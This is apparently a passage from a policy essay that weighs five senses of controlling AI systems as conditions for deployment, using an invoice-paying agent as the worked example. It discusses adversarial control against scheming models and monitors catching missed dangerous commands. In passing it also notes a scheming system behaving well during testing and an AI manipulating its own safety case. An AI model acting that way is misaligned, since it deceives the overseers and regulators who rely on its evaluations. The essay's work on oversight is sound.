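An inspector could check in an afternoon that the bank won't release more than $50,000 a day, but nobody can check in advance that the agent will never cause a disaster, though that is a good aim.

Covering the serious harms is harder, because no list of them will ever be complete. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that safety cases can't rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety. That is a good reason to keep a way of stopping the system as well. The list is still needed, because without it testers would not know what to test.

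Findings also go out of date. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes the standard definition of a safety case, which covers only "a given application in a given operating environment". A company can change an agent's model, instructions and permissions in one day, whereas a car keeps the same brakes for years. And if a rule doesn't specify who must meet it, the developer, deployer and cloud provider can each assume that another will.

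A spelling checker doesn't need to be under control in any of these senses. For systems that could do serious harm, a sense of control is *necessary* if no such system should be deployed without it, and *sufficient* if it would be enough on its own to justify deployment.

### State controllability

The best reason to require state controllability is that the people responsible for a system should be able to return it to a safe state from any state it gets into. But state controllability doesn't guarantee that they know which input to use or that the input will work in time. It isn't necessary for safety, because the sealed chess player is safe without it, and it isn't sufficient, because the stolen model has it and is still dangerous.

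The part about safe states is worth keeping. A company should show that its staff can get the system from any operating state into a safe one, with a known command and within a stated time. The inspector should test this at awkward moments, such as just after the invoice agent has sent the bank 500 payments for release at five o'clock. Switching off the agent would leave all 500 in the queue, so the safe state is "agent off and queue frozen", and the company needs a command that does both.

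### Constraint enforcement

Relying on constraint enforcement alone means accepting three premises: every serious harm amounts to breaking some limit, a controller can hold those limits against an assumed range of disturbances, and that range is wide enough.

Engineers can often prove or test that a controller keeps a system within its limits over a range of conditions. For an AI system, that range is wide enough only if it includes everything the system could do on purpose. If it does, constraint enforcement and adversarial control are nearly the same where serious harm is concerned.

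The weakest premise is that an agent can do serious harm only by breaking a limit. Payments are easy to limit, but nobody knows how to write a limit that stops a research agent from giving subtly wrong advice. Limiting the accounts, networks and machines an agent can reach works against theft and escape, but it doesn't prevent the harm done when people follow bad advice.

Constraint enforcement is still necessary for every harm that a limit can prevent, because without the limit, people depend on the system's good behaviour. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes a similar principle in other industries, which prefer inherently safe designs to guards, and guards to instructions, which people may not follow. For example, an agent without access to the payroll can't leak it, even if it would ignore an instruction not to.

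### Operator controllability

People sometimes notice things that nobody thought to write a rule about. A clerk might query an invoice for clearing snow in July, for example. But a human operator can't be necessary in every case, since Britain plans to authorise self-driving vehicles that nobody is monitoring. Having an operator isn't sufficient either, because operators miss so much.

How much an operator adds depends on what the other safeguards let through. In Anthropic's test of Claude Code, the testers caught only about 5% of the dangerous commands the automated checker had missed. A company that uses such a checker should assume that its reviewers will catch about 5% of the dangerous commands it misses. Operator controllability is useful alongside other safeguards if the company measures it with those safeguards running.

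### Right of control

A right of control is the easiest of the five to verify, because an inspector can read the contracts. It also identifies who can be held to the condition. The sealed chess player is safe even while its ownership is in dispute, but a regulator would have nobody to license. A right of control is therefore necessary, but it is not sufficient, because OpenAI had one throughout the attack on Hugging Face.

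A company's right of control is more useful if the person on duty has the authority to exercise it. A clerk who must find a director on a Friday evening before suspending the agent can't do much with that right. A bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026 would also give regulators authority to throttle a model, limit access to it, suspend it or order a complete shutdown, according to Rep. Lieu's office. Somebody still has to be able to carry out such an order, so a condition of deployment should require both the authority and the means.

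### Adversarial control

Nobody can yet verify alignment, so the argument for adversarial control still holds wherever people can put an upper limit on the harm a system could do. Leike's objection casts doubt on whether they can do that for research agents.

The best reason to require adversarial control anyway is that it doesn't depend on knowing the system's goals. Safeguards that hold against a system trying to defeat them will usually hold against one that is only faulty. This makes adversarial control necessary for systems that could do serious harm, unless somebody finds a way to verify alignment.

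Control in the AI safety sense isn't a sufficient condition of deployment, because safeguards can raise an alarm that nobody has the authority to act on. The definition also focuses on a hostile system, but a user who wants to make a nerve agent and a model that will help are more dangerous together than either is alone. Testers should therefore play both the user and the model in the same test.

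| Sense | Testable before release | Covers serious harm | Stays valid | Names who must meet it | Role in a condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State controllability | Rarely, for AI models | No | Not after a model update | No | Not necessary, except for reaching a safe state |
| Constraint enforcement | Yes, if someone can define the limits | Only harms that a limit can prevent | Yes, if the system can't change the limits | No | Necessary, but sufficient only where limits cover every serious harm and hold against resistance |
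| Operator controllability | Yes, in realistic trials | Only what a person notices in time | Not if the task or staff change | Partly | Useful only in combination |
| Right of control | Yes, from documents | No | Usually | Yes | Necessary, not sufficient |
| Adversarial control | Yes, with a large margin of error | Yes, for the harms tested | Not if the model, permissions or safeguards change | Not by itself | Necessary, not sufficient |

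### A combined condition

No row of the table meets all four criteria, but a combination could. A named company could put a system that might do serious harm into use only after showing that:

- stated limits on serious harm hold, with a stated probability of failure, even if the system and its users try to break them;
- a named party has the authority and the tested means to stop the system before the harm becomes unacceptable; and
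- its evidence relies on human intervention only as far as realistic tests have measured it.

The company would also list the model version, permissions, safeguards and kinds of user that the evidence covers. The finding would lapse if any of these changed in a way that the evidence didn't allow for.

The first two parts are both needed, because a limit determines how fast harm can build up, and the time it takes to notice and stop the system determines how long the harm continues. Losses from the invoice agent could continue for years under a limit if the company had no way of stopping it. Without a limit, the agent could empty the account in a minute, even if the company had a way of stopping it. The third part prevents the company from making its figures look better by assuming that the clerk is attentive.

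The stated probability of failure needs a generous margin, since testers may have missed something. The EU Code of Practice already calls for a margin that allows for weak testing, bypassed safeguards, and abilities that improve after the assessment. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that developers' own policies often omit such margins.

### Applying it to the invoice agent

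Suppose the company can't accept a loss of more than $300,000. The bank limits payments to $50,000 a day, which the agent can't change, and the accountant checks them every fifth working day. The agent could therefore misdirect at most $250,000 in unreviewed payments, which is within the company's limit.

Payments above $500 don't count towards the ceiling, because the clerk has to approve each one. To find out how far it can rely on the clerk, the company slips 50 forged invoices into ordinary work over several months, and the clerk stops 45, or 90%. With so few trials, the company can be 95% confident only that the true rate is at least about 80%. A forged invoice for $2 million might have a one in five chance of getting through. That risk is too high for the company to rely on the clerk alone, so it needs another limit. It could have the bank send payments above $500 only to accounts on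 a list that the agent can't edit.

The company is the named party. The clerk, or a trained substitute on the clerk's days off, can suspend the agent and freeze the bank's payment queue without asking anyone, and the company rehearses this on a working day. The company also removes the agent's permission to delete records in suppliers' systems, which the agent doesn't need for paying invoices. An ordinary company could do all of this.

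### A general-purpose model with many uses

The developer of a general-purpose model can't do the same for every customer, and customers can't simply reuse the developer's evidence. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried reusing such evidence for an imaginary company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people and wants Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to write their software. Google DeepMind had published a safety case arguing that scheming by its models could not cause severe harm when the company used them internally.

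RobotCorp couldn't rely on that case because it assumed Google's own oversight, and as the paper notes, "A customer acquires the AI, not the oversight environment". Reviewers had also taken "severe harm" to mean harm of more than $1 billion, but RobotCorp would not accept more than $10 million. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers supply *safety application conditions* with each model, stating the assumptions under which a safety claim holds and what the customer must do to make them true. Suppliers of safety-critical parts for cars and railways already provide something similar.

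The combined condition could be divided in the same way. The developer would show that limits hold against harms that no customer could contain, such as theft of the weights or help with biological weapons. Each deployer would show that limits hold in its own use. It would be reasonable to require the deployer's demonstration when the model can spend money, run programs on important computers or operate machinery, but not for every chat.

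*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) similarly proposes authorising each deployment rather than the model. It would score a deployment on risk, alignment, externality, control and auditability. This focus is sensible, but a high auditability score should never make up for a low control score, because good records don't prevent a disaster.

Some risks are invisible to any single deployer. If 10,000 companies each accept a possible loss of $10 million, and one faulty update affects them all in the same week, their combined losses could reach $100 billion. The developer should therefore release updates gradually and be able to withdraw them from every customer at once.

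Limits on what a model will tell its users are also hard to enforce. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* mentions a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies. A model that would give dangerous help to a determined member of the public could fail the condition for general release but still meet it for release to a small group of vetted scientists.

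### Openly released weights

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't shut down copies or enforce limits on them. An open-weight model can therefore pass only if it cannot do serious harm even after someone has tried to make it dangerous. Testers would need to retrain it on dangerous material, connect it to useful tools and spend at least as much as a serious criminal group could. They should leave a wider safety margin than for other models, because nobody can recall the weights if the test was wrong.

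Training a model to forget dangerous knowledge probably won't be enough. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that this works in most situations, but determined users can easily bring the knowledge back. Leaving the material out of the training data looks more promising. There is some evidence that models trained this way can robustly lack knowledge of complex scientific subjects, although the method does not work well for simpler tendencies such as toxic language. An open model might therefore meet a deployment condition on biological weapons even if users could easily get it to produce toxic language.

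Supporters of open weights can object that a similar model is often available already, so one more adds little danger. Open release also lets outsiders study the model and keeps power from concentrating in a few companies. A regulator could reasonably consider how much danger a release adds. But if each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, many small increases in danger could add up to a large one.

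The Future of Life Institute's *Vision Into Action Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) would require testing of advanced open-weight models in secure environments and make developers legally responsible for taking all reasonable measures to prevent retraining for illegal purposes. The testing fits the combined condition well. The duty to take reasonable measures is weaker, because a developer could meet it and still fail to prevent the retraining.

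### Requiring alignment instead

Some people would rather require that a system be aligned. Limits cover only the harms that somebody anticipated, whereas an aligned system would also avoid the others. Limits also make a system less useful, and they are likely to fail once the system is much more capable than the people who set them.

For these reasons, alignment would be the better condition if anyone could test for it. Barrett and colleagues, in their work on RobotCorp, know of no safety case that uses a model's alignment to show that it can't cause harm in any deployment. If researchers learn to produce one, a regulator should accept it in place of evidence that the limits on the model would hold even if it resisted them. The developer would still need limits on what users could do with the model and a way to stop it, because people can steal, trick or retrain an aligned model.

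The argument about very capable systems is harder to answer. But if no one can show that such a system is either aligned or under control, the argument supports keeping it out of use rather than releasing it with less evidence.

### Requiring safety, whoever is in control

Others would set a standard for outcomes and let designers decide how to meet it, as Britain does for self-driving vehicles. Most people care whether an AI system hurts anyone, not who could have intervened. A rule about control might also force companies to keep a human operator who makes the system worse.

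This approach works well where harm is modest and frequent enough to count, but badly for rare disasters. To show with 95% confidence that a system has less than a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, a company would need about 30,000 years of use without a catastrophe. It could run 30,000 copies for a year, but then it would be deploying the system before showing that it was safe. A scheming system could also behave well for the whole test.

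The combined condition resembles a safety standard, since its first part limits harm and it doesn't require an operator. The main difference is that someone must be able to stop the system even if the evidence of safety looks excellent. This is worth requiring because the evidence might be wrong.

### Control over goals

Chin and colleagues, who define control as setting and achieving goals, doubt that control over AI is the right thing to aim for. They give four requirements for control in their sense:

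1. People can set attainable goals, and change or abandon them when circumstances change.
2. They have a working *control loop*, which senses what is happening, decides what to do and acts, over and over again.
3. They have requisite variety, meaning enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. They must also be willing to use it, since a powerful heater won't warm a room in a blizzard if its settings never let it run at full power.
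4. The goals of the people and machines they rely on are sufficiently aligned with their own.

The last two requirements can conflict. A delivery company that gives its drivers more freedom helps them cope with closed roads, but also gives them more opportunities to act against its interests. Chin and colleagues conclude that nobody ever has absolute control.

Under this approach, people can lose control even if no AI system gains it. One example is a court swamped with fake evidence that people have made with AI. Every model involved might have passed the combined condition, because no single one did anything disastrous. Any condition that applies to one system at a time has this gap. But no developer could prove before a release that the courts will still work in five years, so governments would need other policies, such as more funding for courts or rules about evidence.

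The approach's requirement that people be able to change their goals could improve the condition, because it implies that a company must be able to manage without its AI system. A company that has dismissed everyone who knows how to pay an invoice may be unable to go without the system, even if its stop button works. A company could show that it can manage by paying its suppliers without the system for one day every three months.

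### When control over another agent is wrong

The philosopher Sven Nyholm questioned in 2022 whether more control over AI is always better. According to Chin and colleagues, Nyholm regards self-control as usually good but control over other people as usually bad, with slavery as the extreme case. If an AI system is an extension of its user, controlling it resembles self-control and might even be a virtue. If it were a person, complete control over it would be wrong, even though a lack of control might be dangerous.

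Nyholm doubts robots will become persons, but he thinks wanting complete control over a robot that looks and behaves like a human is still uncomfortable because of what it symbolises. One solution is to avoid making robots look human without a good reason, but that wouldn't help if some AI systems turned out to have interests of their own.

In reply to Nyholm, the philosopher Vacek suggested that limited but still considerable control over AI would be desirable. The combined condition is roughly this. It requires only that a system be unable to do serious harm and that somebody can stop it, so the objection has less force against it than against a requirement of complete obedience. People accept comparable limits on one another. A bank clerk can't approve a million-dollar loan alone, and a hospital can suspend a surgeon while it investigates a death. If AI systems might have interests, stopping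 one should mean pausing it and keeping its weights rather than deleting them.

### Who should judge the evidence

Developers know the most about their models, but they gain the most from a favourable result. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, many early audits described as "external" let the developer choose and pay the assessor, decide what to assess and perhaps veto the publication of bad results. Proposed remedies include shared funding, rotation among auditors on a regulator's list, and a legal right to publish critical findings.

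A government should decide how much risk is acceptable, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for catastrophic aircraft accidents. Independent testers should try to break the safeguards, and a regulator should decide whether the evidence is good enough.

Testers need access to much more than the model's answers, because tests based on answers alone tend to miss risks. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would give the government access to an AI system's data, weights and architecture, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*. But each extra copy of the weights increases the risk of theft, so testers should work on the developer's own secure computers where possible. Few organisations outside the developers have the necessary skills, and a regulator would need years to build them.

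Regulators also have to be careful with evidence that an AI system helped write. Barrett and colleagues warn that such a system could manipulate the safety case or make it too complicated for anyone to understand. They suggest that whoever makes the decision should first show they can explain the case, reason about it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. They designed tests of these abilities for RobotCorp but did not try them on anyone.

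### When no system passes

If no system passes, the default should be to deploy none, though a narrower use may still be possible. The RobotCorp team could not make a case for using Gemini throughout the company, so they reduced the plan to a coding agent for product developers and added new safeguards. This still wasn't enough for deployment, so they changed the question to whether the company should invest in better controls and more evidence.

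The burden of proof determines what happens in a doubtful case. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) describes a proposal under which the American government could block a model it found to pose an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. If the evidence were unclear, the government couldn't make that finding and the company could release the model. The Future of Life Institute argued in its 2024 recommendations that the developer should have to prove a model suitable for release, in which case unclear evidence would keep the model off the market. The developer should have the burden when the possible harm is very great, because it can produce the evidence more cheaply than anyone else.

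Other proposals wouldn't wait for individual results. *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, from Sen. Sanders's office, describes legislation that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. A pause has drawbacks, including delayed medicines and the chance that less careful countries will take the lead. But if companies are sure that a regulator will relax the condition whenever everyone fails it, they have little reason to do the difficult research needed to pass.

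### Internal use and training

A condition that applied only to public release would miss some of the most dangerous uses. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that companies often give their own staff access to models with fewer safeguards, including versions that comply with any request. A model used inside the company may also be able to change experimental code, start training runs and direct other AI systems.

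Current and proposed laws differ in how far they cover a developer's internal use of its own systems. Kwon and Casper find that the Hawley-Blumenthal bill could be enforced only against systems released outside the company. California's SB 53 covers internal use, but mainly through confidential summaries of risk. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), whether the EU's law applies to internal use is an open question. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, proposed on 4 December 2026, would require independent testing before dangerous systems are "used or deployed", which seems to include use by the developer.

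Regulators can't inspect systems they don't know exist. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers disclose what their internal models can do, how staff use them, which safeguards apply and who is responsible. Kwon and Casper point out that nuclear regulators go further and keep inspectors on site.

Developers have to run a model to find out how dangerous it is, so the condition should apply in steps rather than require proof of safety before the first run. A new model could start on a sealed computer, where the developer would need to show only that the seal holds. The developer would need more evidence before letting the model run programs on the company's network, and more again before connecting it to the internet. The same steps should apply during training, when some models already write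 and run programs. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to disable safeguards in its July tests, but this left the test environment as the main limit on the agents, so the company should first have shown that the environment would contain them.

### Later updates

*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) observes that traditional safety cases assume a fairly stable product, fairly stable evidence and changes that people manage. None of these can be assumed for an AI agent. Repeating every test after every change would be impractical, especially at a company that changes its models daily. But without a rule about which changes matter, the developer will decide. Kwon and Casper note that this is already largely how the EU's rules work for the most capable models.

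A better rule would depend on which assumptions a change affects. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) says that an update may need only local checks if it leaves a component's connections to the rest of the system unchanged, but may invalidate several safety claims if it changes them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds that developers should compare each version with the previous one and be able to return to it. But a hundred updates that each add a little risk could together add a lot, so developers should also compare each version with the one that originally passed.

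When the invoice agent's developer updates the model, the company needs to test again whether the agent can break into the bank's software or deceive the accountant, but it doesn't need to retest the bank's ceiling.
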